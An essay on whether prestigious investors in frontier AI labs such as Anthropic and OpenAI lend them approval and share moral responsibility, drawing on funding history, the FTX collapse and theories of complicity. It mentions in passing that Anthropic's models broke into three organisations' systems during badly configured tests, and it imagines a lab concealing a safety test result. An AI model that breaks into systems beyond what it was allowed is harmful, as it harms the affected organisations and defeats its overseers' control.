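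OpenAI asked investors in its $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024 not to fund five competitors, sources told Reuters (TimesLIVE, *OpenAI tells investors to not invest in five AI startups*, 2024). The list included Anthropic, Elon Musk's xAI, and Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI. The request suggests that OpenAI thought its backers could help its rivals, but it may have feared the loss of money or confidential information more than the loss of prestige.

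The request evidently did not make investors' names exclusive to one lab for long. Brad Gerstner, founder of the investment firm Altimeter Capital, had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic by September 2026, when Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic eyes IPO despite AI safety warnings* quoted him on the "huge appetite to invest in the AI leaders". Several of the largest funds had also invested in both. If an investor would have backed both labs anyway, displacing it from one gives the other nothing extra.

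The possibility matters most when investors choose only one lab. In the earlier invented case, an equal name would have stepped in 80% of the time, so the investor's total effect on its own lab was $8 million. If half of the investors displaced in this way go on to back a rival they would otherwise have avoided, and each one's name brings the rival $30 million, this adds 0.80 × 0.50 × $30 million = $12 million to the rival's funding on average. The effect on the whole field is then $20 million, before counting the displaced investor's own cash.

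With a scarcer name, which an equal would have replaced only 20% of the time, the same calculation adds just $3 million for the rival, for a total of $29 million. The difference between an easily replaced name and a scarce one was $18 million for one lab, but is only $9 million for the field. Investors with many equals may therefore underestimate their effect on the field, because an equal who would have replaced them may back another lab instead. But the $12 million depends on the rival having room for more capital and no equally famous backers of its own, and both assumptions are often false for large labs.

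### Private and public refusals

A prestigious investor who wants to avoid endorsing a lab can decline to invest, but outsiders usually don't find out. Wei Dai turned down Anthropic and didn't say so publicly until about two years later. Investors also have ordinary reasons to keep quiet, since they may want to join a later round and founders may not invite back someone who has criticised them.

When refusals are private, a lab can keep asking until someone agrees. Suppose a lab can approach up to four of the experts in the example, one after another, and none of them learns what the others decided. Onlookers hear only that an expert has invested. If they think the lab asked one expert, they will put its chance of success at 80%. If they know it could have asked four, they should put it at about 63%, because even a lab that is going to fail has a good chance of finding at least one expert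 among the four who likes it. If they learned that three experts had refused before the fourth accepted, they should lower their estimate to about 6%.

A public refusal could therefore be far more informative than an extra endorsement, particularly for a lab that already has many backers. It could also make an equally prestigious investor less likely to step in, since other respected investors may take the reasons for refusing seriously, or may not want to explain why they accepted what a peer had refused on principle. If those public reasons cut the chance of a replacement from 80% to 60%, the effect of the investor's name in the invented case doubles from $6 million to $12 million.

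An investor who refuses to buy shares has to say why, because a fund may also decline when it thinks the price is too high, owns a stake in a competitor or has run out of money. Onlookers also have to believe the reasons, and they are more likely to if the refusal lost the investor money. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, publicly resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 before his shares had fully vested, and accused the company of gambling with people's lives. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that his resignation made headlines around the world. But he still owned shares in OpenAI, which he had accused of the same thing. After people ridiculed him for saying that he liked money, he promised to give the value of those shares to AI safety organisations.

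Anthropic's IPO that November suggests that public criticism may do little once a lab is successful. Before the sale, more than 80 researchers, executives and academics signed a statement calling the company reckless, according to UA.News' *More than 80 experts warn investors ahead of Anthropic’s IPO*. They included Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, urged people to think twice before investing. Investors still ordered about six times the shares on offer.

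This does not show that public refusals fail. As far as we know, Anthropic had not offered the signatories a special place in the sale, so they were criticising the company rather than turning it down. We also don't know what the orders would have been without the statement. Many buyers may have agreed that the technology was dangerous and still expected it to be profitable. Tegmark complained that Anthropic was presenting its work on self-improving AI to investors as a competitive advantage, so a warning about how powerful its systems were becoming could even have encouraged some investors to buy.

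A refusal might have had more effect in 2021, when Anthropic had no revenue and a handful of people from the same circles were considering its first round. If one of the most respected among them had declined and publicly explained why, the others would have had to consider his reasons before investing, and recruits could have read them before accepting a job.

### What happened when FTX's name became a liability

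Anthropic lost a famous backer's prestige when Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, went bankrupt in November 2022. FTX had put $500 million into the company, reportedly for a 13.56% stake, when Bankman-Fried was a celebrated young billionaire and a prominent effective altruist. Tallinn has pointed out that this investment came after the first round, when Anthropic was already well under way. Bankman-Fried later went to prison for fraud.

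FTX's collapse is a useful case because Anthropic kept the $500 million FTX had invested, while Bankman-Fried's approval became an embarrassment. If respected names were essential to raising capital, Anthropic should then have struggled to raise more.

Anthropic went on to raise more money, including $300 million that Google had invested by the spring of 2023, according to Semafor's interview with Tallinn. Anthropic then announced a $450 million round led by Spark Capital, with Google and the investment arms of Salesforce and Zoom participating. In June Semafor reported that Anthropic had raised $750 million in several months, at a valuation of $4.6 billion, and had gone from "virtually unknown" to one of the hottest companies in the AI boom. Later that year Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion. PYMNTS's *It's Not Just FTX* put the value of Anthropic, which the lawyer who took over FTX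 had reportedly dismissed as "just a bunch of people with an idea," at more than $20 billion, about five times its value in March.

Respectable investors also bought FTX's shares in Anthropic. In March 2024 FTX's bankruptcy estate asked the court to let it sell most of its stake for $884 million, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. The largest buyer was a company linked to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, and others included the trading firm Jane Street and funds managed by Fidelity. None of this money went to Anthropic. Google and Amazon had already invested by then, so the new owners' reputations cannot explain how Anthropic recovered from its association with FTX.

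These events show that a lab can raise billions of dollars after one of its best-known backers is disgraced, but his name may already have helped Anthropic attract investors or staff in the months before the collapse. Anthropic also still had Tallinn, Moskovitz and Schmidt, so it never had to manage without respected backers.

The timing is an even bigger problem. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy, and investors were soon looking for other companies that could build something similar. Anthropic was one of very few, and its fundraising might have gone even better without the scandal. Menlo Ventures' partner remembered 2023 as a lonely time to invest in the company, which suggests some investors stayed away, though he did not say FTX was the reason.

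Bankman-Fried was also easy to disown. Amodei told Big Technology that he had seen enough red flags to keep Bankman-Fried off the board and give him non-voting shares. Bankman-Fried was disgraced for what he had done with his customers' money, which gave people little reason to think worse of Anthropic's models. They would have had much more reason if the disgraced investor had been known for judging AI safety, or if an investor had resigned after concluding that the lab was dangerous.

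A study of every company that FTX backed could show more. If those companies found it harder to raise money in 2023 than similar companies with other investors, losing FTX's endorsement probably hurt them. But the comparison would measure the damage from a disgraced investor, which may be much larger than the benefit of a respected one.

### Whose name is hardest to replace?

The argument that prestigious investors are replaceable is strongest for financial investors in large late rounds. By then, a lab has revenue that anyone can examine, many famous shareholders and usually other funds waiting to invest. The argument is weaker when a round struggles, as OpenAI's did in the autumn of 2026, but then the investor's money is at least as scarce as its prestige.

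An early financial investor is harder to replace because fewer people will take the risk, and doubt is greatest before the first respected firm invests. Even so, investors respond to strong founders, as the AngelList emails suggested, so a second firm of similar standing may come forward within months. One investor who had dinner with Amodei during the 2023 fundraising told Mathews he was struck by how frightened Amodei seemed when talking about AI's risks.

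The reply is much weaker for early safety-minded investors. A profit-seeking fund could have supplied Tallinn's money in 2021, and he thinks one would have. But its investment could not have shown a worried researcher that someone who feared AI had examined the founders and decided to back them. Perhaps three or four other people could have given that assurance, and some of them may have shared his doubts. Tallinn told Semafor in 2023 that his plan to steer AI through investments had failed, but his name may still have helped the labs hire.

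Safety-minded investors who come late are harder to generalise about. Mathews notes that many of Anthropic's early backers had ties to effective altruism, so one more would have added little to what people already believed. By 2026 onlookers could also judge the company by its conduct, and owning a stake was no longer much evidence of an investor's values. Of the six investors Mathews interviewed about the dispute with the Pentagon, one disagreed with Anthropic's refusal to drop its restrictions, while another thought the refusal was right even if it cost the company money. But a respected critic who changed his mind and invested after the 2026 security incidents would have attracted attention, because hardly anyone else could have sent the same message.

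## Is an investor responsible for the approval its money implies?

Suppose a respected investor puts $5 million into a new frontier lab, and several researchers join partly because of the investor's name. The lab later hides the results of a safety test and releases a model that helps criminals break into hospital computers. The investor knew nothing about the test and had no part in releasing the model, but many people would still think the investor was partly responsible.

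People who hold an investor responsible for the approval its money implies might have either of two reasons. According to the argument from influence, approval changes what other people do, so an investor whose approval attracts researchers to a lab shares responsibility for what they help build there. According to the argument from participation, backing a wrongful project is objectionable even if it changes nothing. If someone equally respected would have taken the investor's place, the argument from influence is much weaker, but the argument from participation is not.

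### Approval that changes what others do

Philosophers have developed a version of the argument from influence for shoppers. In *Unethical Consumption & Obligations to Signal*, Lawford-Smith (2015) asks what one consumer should do about goods such as sweatshop clothing. She first concedes something like the replaceability defence. If a shop reorders T-shirts 100 at a time, one customer's purchase usually doesn't change how many the factory produces. Occasionally it triggers an order for 100 more, but she thinks the chance of this is often too small to create a duty not to buy.

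She bases the duty on other people's beliefs instead. Many people who dislike sweatshops do nothing because they think nobody else will act, although together they could change how factories are run. So each of them should avoid giving the others reason to believe nobody is willing to cooperate. She thinks the best way to do this is often to buy ethically made goods in public.

Some of this applies even better to investors than to shoppers. Lawford-Smith says that a person's signal influences more people if they think highly of her status, intelligence and virtue, and prestigious investors are unusually well regarded in all three respects. Like Spence, she thinks a signal is more believable when the sender has to give something up to send it. If someone wears a T-shirt to show that she is cutting her emissions, she is less convincing once you learn that activists are giving the shirts away.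 Turning down shares in a promising lab can cost an investor millions of dollars.

Lawford-Smith argues that we should weigh the cost of a duty against the good at stake, so a duty can demand a cost this large if it might achieve a great deal. An investor who would have given the profits to charity must also count the lost donations. Wei Dai, who turned down Anthropic in 2021, later said he did not regret it, partly because he had trouble finding projects that he was confident would not do more harm than good.

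The comparison with shoppers is weaker on what a joint refusal could achieve. Consumers together provide all of a clothing company's revenue, but safety-minded investors provide only a small part of a large lab's capital. A joint refusal would have had a better chance in Anthropic's first round, but the few people involved could have arranged it by phone, without any public signal.

Lawford-Smith also calls the consequences of signalling "momentous", because people who respond to a signal influence others in turn and the effect grows exponentially. Growth is exponential only if each person influences more than one other on average. If each influences 0.5 others, the total including the first person is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which approaches 2. At 0.8, it approaches 5. Among a few dozen potential recruits who all know each other, there would also soon be no one left to influence.

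A bigger difficulty is that her argument can support endorsing a lab as easily as refusing to endorse it. She recommends buying ethical goods partly because "it's harder to communicate our omissions", and an investor's nearest equivalent is publicly backing a more careful lab. Her readers can also mostly agree that sweatshops are bad, but investors disagree about whether a particular lab makes the world safer, and one who sincerely thinks it does would have a reason to say so.

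An investor therefore can't use the argument from influence to decide which labs deserve its approval. The argument does support a more modest duty not to mislead people. An investor who thinks a lab is dangerous should not let its own name persuade worried researchers that the lab is safe.

### Taking part without making a difference

Many harms have so many contributors that none of them makes a noticeable difference. In *Complicity*, Kutz (2000) gives the example of people who are connected to a wrong because they own stock in a company that does business in a country that jails dissidents. He argues that if people were accountable only for harm that would not have happened without them, nobody might be accountable for what a large group does together.

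Kutz's chapter *Complicity, Conspiracy, and Shareholder Liability* opens with his principle, "Participation means implication." On this view, people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally do their part in it, even if they don't want the result. In *Does Kutz's Theory of Joint Action Attribute Responsibility to Shareowners?* (Smith, 2014), an employee who cares only about her salary still takes part in pursuing her company's goal.

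Kutz's conclusion about shareholders is milder than his slogan. In a passage Smith quotes, he writes that shareholders "have done nothing wrong by purchasing stock" and are not to blame. But if their company causes an accident and can't pay for the damage, he thinks they should pay in proportion to their shares. Suppose a lab worth $1.5 trillion leaves $15 billion of damage unpaid. A backer that owns 1% would owe $150 million, and a saver with $300 of shares would owe $3. The law usually protects shareholders from such claims.

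A rule that divides responsibility in proportion to shareholding takes no account of reputation. Under it, a famous backer with 0.1% of the shares, whose name attracted half of the lab's first researchers, would bear a tenth as much responsibility as an obscure fund with 1%. Smith objects that Kutz treats all shareholders alike, whatever they knew or could have done. If lending approval is itself a way of taking part, a famous backer should bear more responsibility than its stake alone would give it.

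Sandbu (2012), in *Stakeholder Duties*, accepts a view close to the replaceability defence but still holds shareholders responsible. He agrees that no single investor's refusal would stop a large company from doing wrong, because the company can raise money from so many others. He also rejects the idea that investors are responsible because they profit, since someone can make the same profit by betting on the share price without owning shares.

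Sandbu asks us to imagine a burglar who sells thousands of tradable shares in his burglaries. Someone who buys one for a cent has not made the burglaries possible, and may only hope to resell it. Sandbu thinks we would still feel that the buyer was "in on the act", because the burglar is now working partly on the buyer's behalf. He argues that a company's shareholders likewise jointly hand over decisions to its managers, who then act for them. Bondholders only lend money, so they bear less responsibility.

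Sandbu accepts that a lender makes a borrower's actions possible if the borrower cannot get money elsewhere. An investor that rescues a lab's first funding round would be in a similar position, and could not defend itself with his point about large markets.

#### Complicity and condoning

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, take a different view of whether effects matter. They developed it partly from experience of emergency medical work in war zones, where aid workers may have to deal with armed groups. Their short summary of the book (2017) defines complicity as contributing to someone else's wrongdoing in a way that has, or could have, a causal effect. They consider involvement that could not affect the wrong to be something less than complicity.

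One way to judge a contribution is by what someone could have expected beforehand. Suppose one assassin kills the victim while a second waits in reserve. The second never fires, but her role was still potentially essential because the first assassin's gun might have jammed. By this standard, an investor can't clear itself by pointing out afterwards that another backer was available, if that was uncertain when it invested.

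Lepora and Goodin measure how essential a contribution is to a wrong by its "centrality", which is the share of the ways the wrong could happen, weighted by probability, in which the contribution would be necessary. Suppose that no equally respected backer would have replaced the investor in 20% of these cases, and that in a tenth of that 20% the lab could not have gone ahead without a backer of that standing. The investor's centrality is then 0.20 × 0.10 = 2%. Being replaceable therefore greatly reduces the investor's responsibility but does not remove it.

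Lepora and Goodin also discuss condoning, which means treating a wrong as if it were acceptable. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a set of notes on the book, lists people who condone a wrong among both "shady non-contributors" and complicit contributors. The difference is whether condoning has any effect. Forgiving a lab for something it will never repeat may contribute nothing. But if investors learn that a lab hid a test result and join its next funding round without objecting, its managers may find it easier to hide another.

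Even these writers give limited support to the idea that approval is wrong when it could not have changed anything. Kutz thinks shareholders should pay for harm but does not blame them, and Lepora and Goodin require at least a possible effect. Sandbu comes closest to supporting the idea, but he leaves open whether a responsible shareholder deserves criticism, owes compensation or should try to stop the company. He also bases responsibility on delegating decisions to managers, not on expressing approval.

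### One investor, three descriptions

Lepora and Goodin say that blame for complicity depends on how bad the wrong is, how responsible a person is for contributing, how large the contribution is and how much the person shares the wrongdoer's purposes. We can use these four factors to compare three versions of the investor that put $5 million into the lab.

Suppose the investor asked the lab to announce the investment and praised the founders in interviews, hoping to attract researchers. It then bears a good deal of responsibility for the researchers' decision to join, because it influenced them deliberately. But it shared only the lab's aim of hiring good people, not the plan to hide a safety test. That should reduce its share of the blame for the release, unless it ignored signs that the founders were dishonest.

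Suppose an investor did not want publicity but agreed to let the founders mention its name to recruits. The recruits may be just as impressed as if the investor had given interviews. Lepora and Goodin hold that knowingly contributing to a wrong is enough for complicity, even without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose. The investor may be less blameworthy because it was reluctant, but it could easily have refused.

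Jaan Tallinn may have been in a similar position. He hesitated to invest in Anthropic because doing so might signal approval. We don't know what the founders told him about how they would use his name, or whether he set any limits on its use.

Finally, suppose the investor put its money in through a company with an unfamiliar name and asked the founders to tell nobody. No recruit could have followed its lead, and its influence was probably limited to encouraging the founders. But it took part just as intentionally as if it had given interviews, so under Kutz's theory it would be equally accountable. Secrecy reduces its responsibility for endorsing the lab, but not for paying for the lab's work. People may also think worse of the investor if it hid to keep the profits and escape criticism.

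The three versions also depend on what the investor could have known. In 2021 Anthropic's backers had to rely on the founders' record and intentions. By November 2026 share buyers could know that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. On the day the shares began trading, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* also reported Dario Amodei's promise that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would remain under human control.

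If an investor bought shares because it reasonably believed this promise, it would not be much to blame if Anthropic later broke it. But once the investor knew the promise had been broken, praising the company's caution or joining another funding round would be harder to excuse.

An investor may be complicit in wrongdoing even if the lab never causes a disaster, because imposing the risk may itself be wrong. Critics often object to the risk that labs impose on everyone, whatever the outcome. Lawford-Smith describes a dangerous factory that collapses at night, when no workers are inside. The owner was lucky, but it was arguably wrong to make people work there. If building advanced AI is wrong for the same reason, an investor is responsible from the moment it invests, even if all goes well. If the risk is justified, the investor may deserve credit for its support.

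### The case for endorsing a careful lab

Tallinn's public comments contain an argument for giving approval to careful labs. He told Semafor in 2023 that Anthropic was "way more safety conscious" than any other lab he had seen. He said it could have released its chatbot Claude much earlier but had waited to address safety concerns. If careful labs receive more support from respected people, they may be able to hire and raise money without copying their less careful rivals.

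An investor's endorsement gives labs a reason to be careful only if careful labs are more likely to get it. Suppose an investor's name brings a lab ten extra researchers. If the investor backs 80% of careful labs and 20% of careless ones, a careful lab gets eight extra researchers on average and a careless one gets two, so being careful gains a lab six researchers. If the investor backs 60% of careless labs instead, being careful gains a lab only two. An investor that backs every lab with brilliant founders gives those labs no reason to be careful.

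The investor must also be able to withdraw its approval, which is difficult once people have acted on it. It can criticise the lab or sell its shares, but researchers who joined because of the investor's reputation may stay. Lepora and Goodin give extra weight to contributions that make what follows hard to change, and helping a lab recruit its founding team may be one of them.

Endorsement may also change who works on AI. A participant in an online discussion of Anthropic argued that if people worried about AI avoid frontier labs, the main effect is to leave the work to people who worry less, and any slowdown is a smaller effect. On this view, a respected backer who draws worried researchers into a lab could make its technology safer. But if managers ignore those researchers, the lab gains talented staff and a more responsible image without becoming more careful. Even then, the endorsement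 could make safety research more respectable outside the lab, as Open Philanthropy hoped when it funded OpenAI.

An endorsement that contributes to something wrong could still be justified overall. Lepora and Goodin accept that complicity might be right when it is the only way to achieve a greater good. An aid worker may have to deal with a militia because there is no other way to reach the wounded. Investors usually have more options, such as paying for safety research at a university.

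The condition that there be no other way also applies differently to two of Tallinn's reasons for investing. Rewarding a careful lab requires other people to know whom he supports, but he could earn the same money for AI safety donations by investing secretly. An investor who justifies the investment by the donations therefore has a reason to own the shares, but not to let the lab advertise the investor's name.

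### Can an investor disclaim approval?

An investor might avoid implying approval by publicly stating its views, including that the investment is not an endorsement. In the online discussion of Dai's refusal, a commenter argued that investing and then doing this seemed fine. He thought the money would be trivial compared with the lab's other funding, and that most other investors would not care whether Dai took part.

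Tallinn has partly done this. In the 2023 interview he criticised labs he had funded for being worried in private and then "publicly trying to avoid any steps that would address the issue". He said Anthropic was dealing with dangerous technology and that he was not sure anyone should be. But he also praised Anthropic's safety work, so a recruit could have taken the interview as a recommendation to join the least dangerous lab. Anthropic had already hired its founding team by then, so the interview could only influence later recruits.

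An investor's disclaimer is believable when the wish to make money fully explains the investment. If someone says, "I think this lab is dangerous, and I bought shares because they will make me rich," the purchase gives us no reason to doubt it. Investing would be better evidence of someone's views than a disclaimer if it required a sacrifice, but a profitable investment doesn't.

A disclaimer saying that an investment isn't approval may not reach the people who need to see it. Suppose 1,000 possible recruits learn that a respected person has invested, and only 300 of them see the disclaimer. If 80% of those 300 believe it, 240 people are no longer misled, but the other 760 may still take the investment as approval. The investor could reach more of them by making the lab agree to include the disclaimer whenever it mentions the investment.

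A disclaimer also does little to answer the argument from participation. In Kutz's theory, people can take part in a project while disapproving of its aim. For Lepora and Goodin, a disclaimer could reduce the investor's blame by showing that the investor does not share the lab's purposes. But someone who publicly calls a lab dangerous and still funds it can't later claim to have been unaware of the danger.

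#### Do critical investors lose access?

Another participant in the discussion doubted that Dai could have invested in Anthropic and then said it was bad for the world. He claimed that companies exclude critical investors, at least from later funding rounds, and implicitly ask their backers not to criticize them. This is plausible, but he presented it as his understanding of how such deals work and didn't name an investor who had been excluded.

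OpenAI asked its backers not to fund certain rivals, and Anthropic reportedly asked its investors to stay silent during its fight with the Pentagon. These requests show that labs try to influence what their investors do and say, but they are only indirect evidence of whether labs punish investors for criticism, since neither request was such a punishment.

Tallinn's criticism shows that an early backer could speak out, but he already owned his shares. Someone still hoping to be invited to invest would have more to lose. People tend to invest in companies they like, so many investors may be silent because they have nothing to criticise, not because they are afraid. Investment contracts and lists of whom each lab invited back would be better evidence than the small number of critics, particularly if some investors had criticised the lab between two rounds.

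Anthropic's listing has reduced this threat. The company could still leave a critic out of a private share sale, but anyone with a brokerage account can now buy its shares without its permission.

#### Does a stake bias judgement?

The same participant warned that owning part of a lab is a "huge moral hazard", because honest criticism or support for regulation could reduce the investor's wealth. Dai gave a similar reason for not investing. For an investor with a $50 million stake, a law that cut the lab's value by 10% would cost $5 million, and few people could be sure that this didn't affect their opinion of the law.

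Giving the profits away does not entirely solve the problem. A donor who plans to spend $50 million on AI safety still wants the shares to keep their value, and may find it easier to excuse the lab because the money is for a good cause. The employee who joined Anthropic in 2021 and wrote down what would make him quit seems to have anticipated this, because he promised himself not to count his pay or his pledged donations as a reason to stay or keep silent.

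These are reasons to expect bias, but they don't show how large it is. Comparing the opinions of investors and non-investors wouldn't show this either, because people who think well of a lab are more likely to buy its shares. Anthropic's IPO might allow a better test. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company set aside up to 20% of the shares for ordinary investors. If any broker chose at random which of its customers received shares, researchers could ask those who did and those who didn't what they think about AI regulation. A difference between the two groups would probably come from owning the shares.

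A stake can also make criticism more persuasive. Shareholders who say that a lab is dangerous or should face stricter laws are speaking against their own interests, so listeners have less reason to suspect a financial motive than when shareholders praise it. Tallinn's doubts about Anthropic may have carried more weight because he had money in the company. But this helps listeners only if the investor speaks up, and one who is biased or afraid of losing access may never do so.

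### What different kinds of shareholding convey

Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, millions of people may come to own a small stake in it. Many of them will not have made any judgement about the company. How much approval a shareholding conveys depends mostly on whether the owner chose that company specifically and whether anyone else knows they own the shares.

| Form of investment | Does the lab receive the money? | What can others infer? |
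|---|---|---|
| Named stake in an early round | Yes | The investor looked at the lab and chose to back it |
| Non-voting shares bought from the lab | Yes | Usually the same, because few people will know about the missing votes |
| Pooled vehicle that invests in a round | Yes | Very little, unless someone reveals who is in it |
| Shares bought from another holder | No | The buyer probably expects a profit |
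| Index fund | No, if it buys on the exchange | Nothing about the saver's opinion of the lab |

Non-voting shares can mislead recruits, who may assume that a safety-minded philanthropist who owns part of a lab can influence it. Without votes, the philanthropist has less power to make the lab deserve his endorsement. By Sandbu's reasoning, he may also be less complicit, since he has no part in choosing the managers who act for him. His effect on recruits, however, may be the same as if he had votes.

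Ordinary buyers of Anthropic's listed shares are in a similar position, even though their shares carry votes. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes through a special share. Another special share lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect four of the seven directors. Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders or the trust. They have delegated decisions to the managers only in a weak sense, because they could not have made those decisions themselves.

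A pooled vehicle hides its members from the public but not necessarily from the lab. Founders could still tell a hesitant recruit that someone she admires has invested. An investor that uses such a vehicle to avoid endorsing the lab should therefore ask the founders to keep its name confidential. It should also find out who votes on its behalf.

Someone who buys shares from another holder can still endorse the lab, but only if people hear about the purchase. If a famous critic of AI announced that she had bought Anthropic shares on the exchange, worried researchers might pay attention.

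Sandbu thinks it would be absurd to hold people who owned BP shares decades before its 2010 oil spill more responsible for the spill than those who owned shares when it happened. That seems right for investors who supplied only money, but less obviously so for an early backer whose name helped a lab hire the people who still run it. Such a backer may have had more influence on what the lab does today than someone who bought its shares last week.

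Index funds convey the least approval because they buy every company in an index, whether a lab is careful or reckless. Smith points out that savers in such funds cannot exclude individual companies, and that members of a pension scheme may not be able to choose or identify the fund manager. She argues that these savers take part in the stock market as a whole rather than in each company. On this view, they would owe something for any profits they made from wrongdoing, but would not be responsible for every company's decisions.

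Anthropic could become eligible for the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies listed on Nasdaq, after 15 trading days. If it joins, many savers will own its shares without having thought about AI. Their ownership would not be evidence that Anthropic is safe, although its place beside familiar companies in the index may make its work seem more normal.

Selling shares is not a clear signal either. Most of Anthropic's existing shareholders agreed not to sell for up to 180 days after the IPO, and the co-founders and holders of more than 0.5% agreed to wait for up to a year, with some exceptions. While these limits last, an early backer may still own its shares without still approving of the company. After that, a sale will be as ambiguous as a refusal to buy, so the next recruit will learn that a backer has lost confidence in Anthropic's safety only if the backer says so.
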